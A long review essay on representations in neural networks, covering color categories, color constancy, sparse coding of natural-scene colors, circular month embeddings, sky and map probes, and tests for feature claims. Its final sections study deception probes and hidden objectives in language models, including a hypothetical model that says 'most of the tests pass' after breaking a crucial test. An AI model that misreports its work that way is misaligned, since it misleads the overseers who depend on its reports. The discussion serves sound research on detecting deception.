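Human color appearance has three dimensions, but people also group colors into categories with blurred edges. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, July 2026) compared eleven image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into vectors, with a model of human color naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model gives each color a degree of membership in each of 86 overlapping categories, so a color can be partly red and partly orange.

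The researchers showed the encoders 330 standard color samples as shaded spheres. They then checked whether samples with similar category memberships also had similar vectors. Some agreement would be likely just because colors in the same category tend to be close together in CIELAB, so they corrected for this with a partial correlation:

$$\frac{\rho_{mf} - \rho_{ml}\,\rho_{fl}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ml}^2)(1-\rho_{fl}^2)}}$$

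Here $\rho_{mf}$ is the correlation between distances in the encoder and distances in the naming model, $\rho_{ml}$ is the correlation between encoder and CIELAB distances, and $\rho_{fl}$ is the correlation between naming-model and CIELAB distances. For example, if $\rho_{ml}$ is 0.7 and $\rho_{fl}$ is 0.6, an encoder with a $\rho_{mf}$ of 0.42 gets a corrected score of zero.

Two *masked autoencoders*, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, agreed best with the naming model. Before the correction, both scored about 0.67, and no other encoder scored above 0.58. After it, they scored 0.46 and 0.47, and the others scored at most 0.28. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network has to keep detailed color information to fill in missing pixels, while one that learns to name objects or match captions can discard much of it. Their results on photographs fit this explanation. The masked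 autoencoders preserved the background's color best, while the encoders trained with captions preserved the main object's color best. They call the explanation an interpretation because the encoders also differed in their training data and other respects.

The input format could also explain the agreement. The naming model calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which it derives from red, green and blue values. A network might agree with the naming model because it was trained to reproduce those same values. The correction removes the effect of distance in CIELAB but not of distance between pixel values, so the study cannot separate the effect of how colors look to people from the effect of the input format. Adding pixel distance as a second control would help.

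The ranking also depends on which human data researchers use. Igali and Shamoi recount that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's judgments of how similar colors looked and found that CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, came closest. In the comparison with color naming, CLIP was well behind the masked autoencoders.

A finer test is whether encoders match people's ability to distinguish very similar colors. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) took 500 colors around each of a set of reference colors, 250 of them too close to the reference for people to notice a difference. It compared those 250 with the 250 that an encoder placed nearest to the reference, and divided the number of colors in both groups by the number in at least one. The best of about 50 encoders scored 0.22, which the paper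 describes as weak agreement. But 250 colors chosen at random from the 500 would include about 125 that people can't distinguish from the reference, for a score of 125/375, or about 0.33. A best score below chance is hard to interpret, so this result is weak evidence about how human-like the encoders are.

An older experiment separates task from format more cleanly. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries and colleagues (2022) started with a network that had learned to name objects in photographs. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new one to sort colored words into a few narrow bands of hue. Then they tested it on all the hues in between to find where its answers switched between bands. When they moved the training bands, these borders mostly stayed in the same places, about seven around the hue circle. The borders should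 have moved too if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. In a similar matching task, ten people placed their borders in much the same places.

The hues in this experiment came from the edges of the cube formed by red, green and blue values, so the format might have produced the borders. The control makes this less likely, because the same kind of network did not divide the hues in a human-like way when trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. The format was also the same, so the task must have made the difference.

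Later work complicates the idea that object recognition produces human-like color categories. Igali and Shamoi found that their eleven encoders, including the masked autoencoders, which learn without object labels, separated the named categories about equally well. They measured clusters of color samples instead of borders between hues, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

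### Color without pixels

Text-only language models receive no pixels, so their color dimensions cannot have come from a camera. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that such models recover part of the layout of CIELAB. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only a weak match in newer models. They gave six models people's descriptions of colors in several languages, some plain, such as "dark green", and others fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night". One of the six models had also learned from images.

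The match with CIELAB ranged from 0 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of similarity. It was highest in the early to middle layers and fell toward the output. The match between languages was stronger, at 0.15 to 0.7. The models seem to organize color descriptions in a similar way across languages, but this organization differs from the way colors look.

Yet simple probes could classify colors with up to 96.7 percent accuracy from the layers where the match with CIELAB was highest. The two findings are compatible because the similarity measure reflects everything the activations contain, and a phrase about a garden at night conveys much besides a color. A probe can pick out the color and ignore the rest. A human-like color layout could therefore exist in a few dimensions of these models without affecting the overall score much.

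Any layout of colors in a language model would have to come from text, and people's use of color words depends on how colors look to them. A close match with CIELAB would be evidence that the model had learned about human color appearance, but it would not show that the model's color dimensions track the reflectances of surfaces.

### Recognizing surfaces under changing light

To test whether a network tracks surfaces, researchers have to vary the surface and the light separately. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, using computer-generated pictures of an object floating in a room. The object had one of 1,600 reflectances measured from Munsell chips, a standard set of color samples, and one of 279 natural lights lit the room. Each network received simulated L, M and S cone responses and had to identify the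 chip. The lights often changed the color signal by more than the difference between neighboring chips, so a network that ignored the light would make many mistakes.

The simplest network, DeepCC, typically identified the exact chip in about 80 percent of pictures under four lights it had not seen in training. Guessing would be right 0.06 percent of the time. A network of the same design trained under only one light hardly ever found the right chip. DeepCC failed when the researchers cut out an object lit by one light and pasted it into a room lit by another. It had evidently learned to use the room to correct for the color of the light, as people do.

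This is good evidence that DeepCC's answers vary with reflectance and stay the same when only the light changes. The researchers did not edit its activations, so they did not establish which internal dimensions produce the answers. To compare its representations with human color appearance, they found the three dimensions in each layer that best captured the differences between chips and fitted them to the Munsell system, which arranges the chips so that neighbors look about equally different.

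In DeepCC's fourth layer, the fit accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Training did not directly reward this fit, since it penalized choosing a neighboring chip as much as choosing a completely different color. The layer also did more than copy the input, because the fit for the raw cone responses was only 66 percent.

In four other network designs, no layer's match exceeded 53 percent, which is worse than the match for the raw cone responses. Yet all four identified chips more accurately than DeepCC, typically scoring 85 to 100 percent. Removing six colored patches from the back wall reduced DeepCC's accuracy to 40 percent, while the other designs lost at most five percentage points.

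Most of the networks did not arrange the Munsell chips in a human-like layout, although the setup favored one. The input came from simulated human cones, and the chips' makers had chosen the colors for how they look to people. However, the comparison used only three dimensions. In the last layer of one of the four designs, three dimensions captured just 54 percent of the differences between chips, so a human-like layout could be present there without being the dominant one.

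Later work supports the idea that networks can achieve constancy in a different way from people, although the clearest example concerns lightness rather than hue. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, asked people and a network to match the reflectance of two gray patches under different amounts of light. On a scale where 1 is perfect constancy, the network scored 0.79 and people scored below 0.4. People relied mainly on the contrast between each patch and its immediate surroundings, and their score fell to 0.09 when that contrast became uninformative. The network's score hardly changed, because the network relied more on shadows and shading.

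The same study found that some rendering software leaves more noise in dimly lit areas, and that a network trained on such images learned to use the noise as a clue to the lighting. The 2022 experiment with Munsell chips did not test whether its networks did the same. But those networks failed when an object was in the wrong room, so any noise on the object itself was not enough to reveal the color of the light.

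*Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) reports a closer resemblance to people. In virtual-reality scenes, the network and human participants both had good color constancy, and both got worse when the researchers removed the same cues. But the researchers had trained the network to answer in CIELAB and penalized its errors by how large they would look to a person. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network would need human-like dimensions if nobody supplied them.

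The Munsell experiment suggests that, at least in simple rendered rooms, networks can identify surfaces accurately under changing light while arranging colors very differently from people. The one network with a human-like arrangement was the least accurate. Hue, saturation and lightness seem to be one of several workable ways to divide up surfaces, and a network's design influences which one it learns. A network could track reflectance without a recognizable hue dimension, or have human-like color dimensions that don't track reflectance.

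## Whether patterns in the data explain constructed dimensions

Even if no single physical variable matches hue, patterns in the world may explain why people see hues. A system that has to describe many scenes compactly will do better with some dimensions than with others, and the best ones depend on the colors in those scenes. The dimensions inside a language model could have a similar explanation, because its training text also has patterns. Researchers can test such explanations by working out from the data which dimensions would describe it efficiently, then checking whether people or networks use them.

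### The colors of natural scenes

Belsten and colleagues took this approach to the unique hues, the red, green, blue and yellow that look unmixed. They used 503 photographs, with about 226 million pixels in total, from five collections made in Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia. They left out pictures of man-made objects because people choose the colors of things like paint and clothing, and those colors could reflect the same human biases they were trying to explain.

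The researchers simulated how each type of cone would respond to each pixel. They divided the responses by that cone type's average for the picture, roughly as the eye adapts to light, and compressed the strongest ones. As described earlier, decorrelating the responses gave a light-dark signal and two signals close to the cone-opponent axes. They then rescaled all three to the same variance so that the light-dark signal wouldn't dominate the others.

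After rescaling, the colors vary equally in every direction, so only the shape of their distribution can favor one direction over another. A bell-shaped distribution would look the same in every direction, giving no reason to prefer red to orange. The actual distribution has *heavy tails*, meaning that most pixels are close to gray but vivid colors are much more common than a bell curve with the same variance would predict. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is zero for a bell curve. It was −0.6 for the light-dark signal, 4.3 for the signal that compares S with L and M, and 27.0 for the one that compares L with M. The tails were also lopsided. For example, the tail on the reddish side of gray was heavier than the opposite one.

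Belsten and colleagues suspect that vividly colored things such as fruit, leaves and sky produce these tails, but they have not yet traced the tails to particular objects in the pictures.

### Four to eight directions

To find directions that suit this distribution, the researchers used *sparse coding*. It describes each color $x$ as a sum of steps along $m$ learned directions $a_i$, each of length one. The amounts $s_i$ can't be negative. For each color, the method chooses the amounts that minimize

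$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i s_i a_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

and training adjusts the directions to make this as small as possible on average. The first term is the error. In the second, the sum of the amounts is the length of the path from gray to the color when the steps are laid end to end, and $\lambda$ sets how much that length matters.

Directions line up with heavy tails because indirect paths to distant colors add a lot of length. Suppose a vivid color lies 5 units from gray. The path to it is 5 units long if a direction points straight at it, but about 7.1 units long if the nearest directions lie 45 degrees to either side.

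Because the amounts can't be negative, it takes at least four directions to reach every color in a three-dimensional space. The researchers tried four to eight:

| Number of directions | Where they point | Three pairs of mutually exclusive opposites? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Red, yellow-green, bluish black, bluish white | No, none |
| 5 | Red, yellow-green, blue, black, white | No, only black and white |
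| 6 | Red, yellow, green, blue, black, white | Yes |
| 7 | Red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue or purple | No |
| 8 | Red, yellow, green, blue, black, white, brown, purple | No |

With six directions, the method therefore finds the four unique hues plus black and white, without any information about color names or human judgments. In the model, red and green are never active for the same color, which matches the fact that nothing looks both reddish and greenish. The same is true of blue and yellow, and of black and white.

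This exclusivity is surprising because the opposites do not lie exactly opposite each other. Suppose, for example, that red is at 0 degrees in the hue plane, green at 210 and yellow at 280. One unit of yellow has a length of 1. Making the same color from red and green would take 1.88 units of red and 1.97 of green, a total length of 3.85, so the penalty on length rules it out. A simpler calculation would measure how far the color extends along each direction and set negative results to zero. It would give this yellow 0.17 of red and 0.34 of green at once. Belsten and colleagues found that red and green did overlap when they replaced sparse coding with this calculation.

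The six learned directions also gave smaller errors with shorter paths than two alternatives that kept black and white but used other hues. One alternative used the cone-opponent axes, and the other used teal, lime, orange and purple, which people can also use to describe colors. Rotating the four learned hues together around the light-dark axis made the result worse too. Training had chosen the learned directions to do well by this measure, so their advantage is not very surprising. But the effect of rotation does show that some hues suit the colors in the scenes better than others, since every rotation would have done equally well if those colors had a bell-shaped distribution.

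### What the match leaves open

Belsten and colleagues concentrated on the six-direction model because it matched the unique hues, so the number six did not come from the data. They point out that only six directions give three exclusive pairs, but the reason for wanting three pairs also comes from human color experience. Someone looking for the origin of brown and purple could have chosen eight directions.

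The match is also approximate. People differ in where they place the unique hues, and the angles in the hue plane depend on how the researchers scale its axes. The general pattern appeared in each of the five collections separately. However, the researchers left out another large collection because its basic color statistics were substantially different, and they do not know why the statistics differed.

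The model treats every pixel separately, so it ignores edges, textures and objects. Earlier researchers applied similar methods to small patches of color images and did not find the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues think that mixing color with shape may have hidden the pattern. That is plausible, but the brain receives whole images, so researchers still need to explain how it would separate color from shape.

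If the account is right, the world helps explain the unique hues, but only together with the eye, because the heavy tails are in cone responses and not in the light itself. But explaining why a dimension exists doesn't settle what it represents. The heavy tail toward red is a fact about millions of pixels, while the amount of red in the model when someone looks at a tomato depends on the cone responses to that tomato. The tail explains why red is a convenient unit for describing those responses, much as the size of a human foot explains a unit of length, even though a tape measure marked in feet measures the length of other things.

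### The ancestor of the sparse autoencoder

Bruno Olshausen, one of the researchers on the color study, developed sparse coding for images with David Field in the 1990s, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) descend from it. The two methods minimize nearly the same quantity but differ mainly in that sparse coding searches for the best amounts for each input, while a standard SAE computes them in one linear step and sets negative results to zero. This step resembles the simpler calculation that let red and green overlap. An SAE can learn separate weights for it, so it won't necessarily produce the same overlap, but it doesn't search for the shortest path.

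The color study is encouraging for SAEs in one respect, because its method recovered units that people find meaningful from the distribution of the data alone, using no information about human vision. But the units depended on how many directions the researchers chose. With five directions, yellow-green is a single unit, and with six it splits into yellow and green. Neither result is wrong, since each describes the same colors efficiently for its number of directions.

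Retraining an SAE with new random starting values would not reveal this dependence, because a method could give the same five directions every time. The researchers could compare their results with a century of work on how people describe colors, but someone who trains an SAE with 16,000 features on a language model usually has no such standard for judging whether 8,000 or 32,000 would have been better.

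### Why the months form a circle

Language models often arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often pairs of months occur near each other in text. They worked mainly with *word embeddings*, which are much simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector based only on which words tend to appear together.

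To measure how strongly two words are associated, Karkada and colleagues compared how often the words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Huh and colleagues used nearly the same quantity in their proof about convergence. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February are associated about as strongly as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

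The four seasons give a smaller example of how a circle can follow from associations. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. An embedding method chooses vectors so that the dot product of any two matches their association as closely as possible. Placing spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1) matches every association exactly. The seasons are then evenly spaced around a circle in the right order, although the method received only a table of associations.

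The theorem covers any evenly spaced cycle. Translation symmetry means that each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place. The natural coordinates for such a table are always waves, so month number $t$ gets the coordinates

$$\Big(r_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; r_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; r_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; r_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\;\dots\Big)$$

The first two coordinates go around once a year and form the circle, the next two go around twice a year, and so on. If the association fades smoothly as the interval grows, the faster waves are smaller and appear as ripples on the circle. Years do not repeat, so for years the theorem gives an open curve with ripples, much like the twisting curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

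The predictions fit both the word embeddings that the researchers trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One exception is "May", which is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but is back on the circle in Gemma's activations when the prompt makes the meaning clear. Another exception is the curve for years, which has kinks at the two world wars. These kinks reflect the unusual number of Wikipedia articles about the wars rather than any change in how time passed.

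### A hidden variable shared by many words

The months form a circle in the right order even without the information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues kept those sentences but set the association between every pair of months to the level expected by chance, then recalculated the embedding.

The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers suppose that a hidden variable, the time of year $t$, makes each word more or less likely:

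$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the overall frequency of word $i$, $t_i$ is the time of year when the word is most common, and $g$ is a function that is highest at zero and decreases on either side.

For example, if two words are both 50 percent more common than average in the winter half of the year and 50 percent less common in the summer half, they will occur together 1.25 times as often as chance predicts. If one of them has the opposite seasonal pattern, they will occur together 0.75 times as often as chance predicts. The season produces these associations even if the words are otherwise unrelated.

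With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the table of associations has 625 million entries, and only 144 of them involve two months. The other entries are enough to recover the order of the months. The researchers could still recover it using only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but not using the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

This explains more than the names of the months alone, because the seasons are part of the world and cause people to write about snow at one time of year and beaches at another. But the hidden variable is still the season as it appears in English text. People in New Zealand ski in July, so a model trained mainly on text from there might associate "ski" with different months. The months would form the same circle, but the seasonal words would be on the opposite side.

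### Chords and the night sky

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended this work by proving similar theorems for many other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is a set of changes that move the items around but leave all their associations the same, such as moving along the calendar or rotating a sphere. In each case, the symmetry determines which basic patterns can serve as the coordinates of an embedding, and the text determines how large each one is.

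Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach. The symmetry involves moving every chord up or down by the same amount and a kind of reflection that swaps major and minor. It accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how strongly chords were associated. The theorem then predicted the *circle of fifths*, a standard arrangement in music theory, and the embedding matched it almost exactly.

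For the night sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation, and the basic patterns are *spherical harmonics*, which vary smoothly over a sphere as sine waves do around a circle. The three simplest are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. So if the association between two stars depends only on how far apart they appear in the sky, an embedding should contain a globe of the stars, along with patterns that vary over shorter distances.

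Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had found such a globe a few months earlier. They gave seven language models unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is", using 188 stars, constellations and other objects. A linear fit to the activations could locate an object left out of the fit. In all but one model, the typical error was 12 to 21 degrees at best, about the size of a constellation. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the activations and found the predicted ripples in five of the seven models.

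They also looked for the globe in books. Of 24 astronomy books, four star guides passed a test of whether objects close together in the sky tended to occur together in the text. An embedding based on those four matched the real sky with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the researchers shuffled the positions and 0.92 for the best-fitting activations in one large model. A general sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as long failed the same test, apparently because many of the names usually mean something else in Wikipedia. The researchers estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text like the star guides would produce a globe as clear as the one in the model.

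This is suggestive, but the researchers chose books in which associations already followed positions in the sky, so some resemblance to the sky was likely. The theorems are about word embeddings, so their success with language models has been observed but not proved.

The celestial sphere is an odd thing to represent, because stars that look close together can be at very different distances and no physical sphere connects them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no consistent sign that the models' globes encode those distances. A star's direction from Earth is real, but the pattern the stars form in the sky exists only for observers in our part of the galaxy, much as green, on a relational view of color, is a property that things have for certain perceivers.

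It is also unclear what the models use the globe for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most of the objects other than constellations within 1 degree of their true positions, far more accurately than the globe would allow. The globe was less distinct when the prompts asked about the same objects in more general terms.

### Maps of places

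The debate about such maps became prominent in 2023. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes giving Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and training linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train them. Another probe accounted for 84 percent of the variation in historical figures' dates of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had "basic ingredients of a world model".

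Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could succeed even if the model had no map. If the model only had a separate feature for being in each country, the probe could learn each country's location and add up the results. To check, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The errors more than doubled but were still much smaller than those from guessing. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map.

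They also found individual neurons whose activity followed a place's location or an event's date. When they fixed the value of one of the date neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model, the model predicted different decades for a song, a movie and a book. This is evidence that the model uses its information about dates, but it comes from only one neuron.

The work on symmetry gives another reason why such probes succeed. If places are associated according to the distance between them, the main coordinates of an embedding will be slow waves across the map. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can combine a few of these waves to estimate a position, and they found such waves for the 48 contiguous US states in both word embeddings and Gemma. We should therefore expect a probe to succeed, given the statistics of text.

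Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how far those statistics go. He ran the same test on fixed word vectors, which involve no processing of the name in context. He also used a method that gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so that places with the same name do not get mixed up. On places and people that all the methods covered, he got these results:

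| Source of the vectors | Variation in latitude and longitude explained | Typical error for places | Variation in year of death explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name | 48 and 55 percent | 3,480 km | 54 percent |
| Fixed vector for the Wikipedia article | 79 and 79 percent | 2,448 km | 80 percent |
| Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters | 89 and 90 percent | 758 km | 82 percent |

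Many ordinary words carry hints about location that can be picked up without a map. For example, the vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for the names of American universities.

The percentages make the methods look more alike than they are, because knowing a place's country is enough to explain about 96 percent of the variation. Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the article vectors' error. Llama-2 also orders places within countries better, although still not well. When Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that country membership could predict, a new probe still recovered some of the order within countries. So the activations contain more information about location than country membership alone, but a richer set of word associations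 could perhaps account for it.

He also left out whole continents at a time, and every method then did worse than predicting the average coordinates. This is evidence against the model having a map that works everywhere, but the test is hard. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate the model's coordinates to that region, and a linear probe could fail at this even if the model had a good but curved map.

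The same check matters for features that are harder to measure. Barenholtz took stories by a language model that had been told to not name the character's emotion, and used averaged word vectors to sort them into 12 emotions. This method was right 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. A story about grief contains many words that often appear near "grief", and a probe for deception could likewise succeed by detecting words that often appear near "deception".

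### Tracking the world or only the text

These results may show that a model tracks the world through text, as a person can learn where Osaka is by reading. Alternatively, the model may track only which words appear together, and its map may resemble the world because writers tend to mention nearby places together.

The indirect route is not in itself a reason to choose the second, since a thermometer also responds to temperature only through the expansion of a liquid. The maps, circles and globes vary with the quantities, but to track those quantities, they would also have to stay the same when only other things change. The kinks in the timeline at the world wars show that it shifts with how much people write about a year, which would not affect a good record of time.

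Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier work by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so a map in a model isn't by itself evidence that the model tracks the real world. It shows at most that the text was based on a consistent geography.

The evidence so far supports the text-only interpretation for the basic shapes, because word embeddings produce them from associations alone. It doesn't settle what language models add, because their smaller errors on places and their accurate answers about star positions could come from combining facts or from finer associations. Agreement between different models wouldn't show which explanation is right, since they learn from much the same text.

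To separate the interpretations, researchers need cases where the facts and the associations disagree. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them imply. Réunion, for example, is a region of France, so text about it shares many words with text about Paris, but it lies in the Indian Ocean near Madagascar. A probe trained without such places should put them near Europe if the model's map consists of associations, and near their true positions otherwise.

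A stronger experiment would control the training text. Researchers could invent a country with a few hundred towns and write its guidebooks, news and travel stories so that stated distances and directions follow one map, while the choice of which towns appear together, and the vocabulary around them, follows another. Two towns 300 kilometers apart might often appear together because of a football rivalry. After training a model on this text, the researchers could check which map its activations match. They would then move one town's activations to another position and test whether the model changes its answers about journeys that the text never described.

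If the activations followed the rivalry, the model would be tracking the text, but if they followed the distances and the model's answers changed accordingly, it would be tracking the country the text describes. To test whether the model tracks the real world, the researchers would need text that is partly wrong. They could repeat a false location for a real town in many documents and leave its travel times, climate and neighbors correct. A model that put the town where those correct details imply it is would be correcting its sources, which it couldn't do by copying the most common statement.

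## What each kind of claim has to show

A town whose real location conflicts with the text about it makes a good test, because two accounts of a model's map predict different results for it. Researchers can test other claims about features the same way, but the right test depends on the claim. The claim that a neuron detects curves requires more evidence than the claim that it helps a network sort pictures, because curves exist whether or not the network does.

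### Tests for detectors and constructions

| Evidence | Does a detector claim need it? | Does a construction claim need it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to measure the quantity without the network | Yes | No | Counting the characters in a line |
| Inputs that separate the quantity from its correlates | Yes | No | Lines with equally many words but different numbers of characters |
| Errors where the claim predicts them | Yes | No | A misplaced line break after a stray "@@" |
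| A role in the computation, shown by interventions with the expected effect | Yes | Yes | Replacing the count for 42 characters with another count |
| Correct predictions about the network's behavior | Yes | Yes | Which sums leave an addition network least sure |
| Better results than a random baseline | Yes | Yes | Comparison with a network that has random weights |
| The same finding from a different method | Yes | Yes | A probe and an intervention that agree |

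Correlates matter because lines with more characters usually also have more words. A feature that tracked word count would therefore look like a character counter on ordinary text. Testing it on two ten-word lines, one with 42 characters and one with 60, would show the difference, because it would respond the same way to both.

A detector claim should also let us predict when the network will make mistakes. If a unit that represents dogs fires on a fox in fog, the network should tend to classify the fox as a dog. If it classifies the fox correctly, either the network does not rely on the unit or the unit represents something else.

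A construction claim can make predictions too. If an addition network averages the positions of two numbers on a circle, that circle should help least when the numbers lie on opposite sides of it. Researchers can check this without claiming that the circle matches anything in the world.

Both kinds of claim have to beat random baselines, since SAEs can produce features with convincing labels even from networks with random weights. Both also have to hold up under a second method. That method is a stronger test if it also uses different data, because a probe trained on the same transcripts as an SAE will share any bias in those transcripts.

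A feature that fails as a detector may still pass as a construction. For example, a "deception" feature that is also active for crime novels might help a model write dialogue. A feature that fails both sets of tests isn't necessarily an artifact, because the tests may have been too weak or the label badly chosen. Anyone who claims that a feature is an artifact should show where the artifact comes from, as Delisle and Tan did for SAE features that split up a few enormous activations.

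### Searching for inputs that match

Color scientists learned much of what they know about the eye by finding different lights that look the same. This method needs no prior guess about what the eye measures, and it can rule guesses out. In the four-wavelength example, surfaces A and B match under an even light, although A reflects 50 percent of the light at wavelength 4 and B reflects only 20 percent. The eye therefore can't be tracking reflectance at wavelength 4. *MAME*, a paper on using people's responses to search for such matches, gives the general principle that if a system treats different inputs as equivalent, the inputs share something the system is sensitive to.

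In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the method to networks that recognize images and speech. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for an ordinary photograph. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Later stages receive only this stage's output, so the network also gave both images the same label.

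*Model metamers* are inputs generated to produce the same activations at one stage of a network as a natural input does. When people sorted image metamers into 16 categories, they recognized fewer from later stages than from earlier ones, for all ten image networks tested. At the last stages they did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results, as did image networks that had learned without labels. Changes to training or design made the metamers easier to recognize, but never as easy as natural images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, reports that training on images altered to fool the network helped most.

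The experiment refutes the claim that the late stages ignore the same differences as human vision does across all possible images. It leaves open the narrower claim that they sort ordinary photographs by what is in them. The result could mean that the late stages do not represent dogs or chairs at all. But the networks learned from photographs and not from noise like this, so the late stages could also represent dogs and misclassify some noise as dogs.

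Metamers that were hard for people to recognize were also hard for other networks, so each network seems to ignore some differences that others do not. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes these peculiarities to both training data and network design, and studies metamers across several networks.

The search method also affects what researchers find, because a network treats a huge number of images as equivalent and any search returns only a sample of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search that found equivalent images much farther from the original than metamers are. When these images came from late stages of ordinary networks, other networks recognized them far more often than they recognized metamers.

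To test a single feature, researchers could look for inputs that give the same reading but differ as much as possible in other ways. If a detector claim is right, all these inputs will have the same value of the quantity. If a character-count feature gave the same reading for lines of 42 and 60 characters, the claim would fail for those lines. The search is harder with text than with images because researchers can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. They would have to rewrite passages and keep the versions that left the reading unchanged.

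### Intent and falsity

Suppose that researchers measure a "deception" feature on four kinds of statement by a model and find these average activations (the numbers are invented):

| | False statement | True statement |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to mislead | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not meant to mislead | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A false statement that isn't meant to mislead is an honest mistake. A model might also try to mislead by saying something true, such as "most of the tests pass" when it has just broken the one test that matters.

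Intent raises the activation by 0.7, whether the statement is false (0.9 − 0.2) or true (0.8 − 0.1). Falsity raises it by only 0.1, with or without intent, so the feature mainly tracks intent.

Now suppose that the researchers had collected only deliberate falsehoods and honest truths. They would have seen averages of 0.9 and 0.1, which at least three different features could produce:

| | Feature for intent | Feature for falsity | Feature for knowing falsehood |
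|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehood | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest mistake | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Misleading truth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest truth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

More transcripts of the same two kinds would not help distinguish the three cases, but an alarm set to go off above 0.5 would behave very differently in each. It would miss misleading truths with either the falsity feature or the feature for knowing falsehood, but only with the falsity feature would it also go off at honest mistakes.

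*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility of a feature that separates true statements from false ones, whether or not the model produced them. A model may also have no deception feature. The paper describes a hypothetical system that looks up stored answers, some of which are lies. Nothing inside the system would mark the lies, but someone who knew the right answers could still catch them.

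Researchers can't fill in all four cells without knowing what a model intends. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. Williams and colleagues point out that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tries to detect hidden objectives from behavior alone. The researchers asked models questions about chains of links, some complete and some with a link missing. They treated a consistent difference in performance between complete and broken chains of the same length as a sign of a hidden objective. They also asked a simpler question about the missing link. A model that answered this correctly, but had ignored the missing link in the longer question, had contradicted something it apparently knew. These results are reasonable evidence of inconsistency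 but weaker evidence of intent, because a harmless habit of answering "yes" could also produce a difference in performance.

### What truth and deception probes detect

The 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" presented one of the early truth probes. If Levinstein and Herrmann were right that such probes generalized poorly and that nobody had shown that the models used the information the probes detected, the title was much stronger than the evidence justified.

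In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet them to different degrees. A graded answer seems more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, because a developer mostly needs to know where a probe will stop working.

Broader training data does not always help a probe work on new kinds of data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports training probes on simple factual statements from the language model Gemma 2 9B and testing them on ten more complex deception datasets. Changing the subject matter and structure of the training facts explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. The researchers recommend building probes for particular kinds of deception instead of a single probe for all deception.

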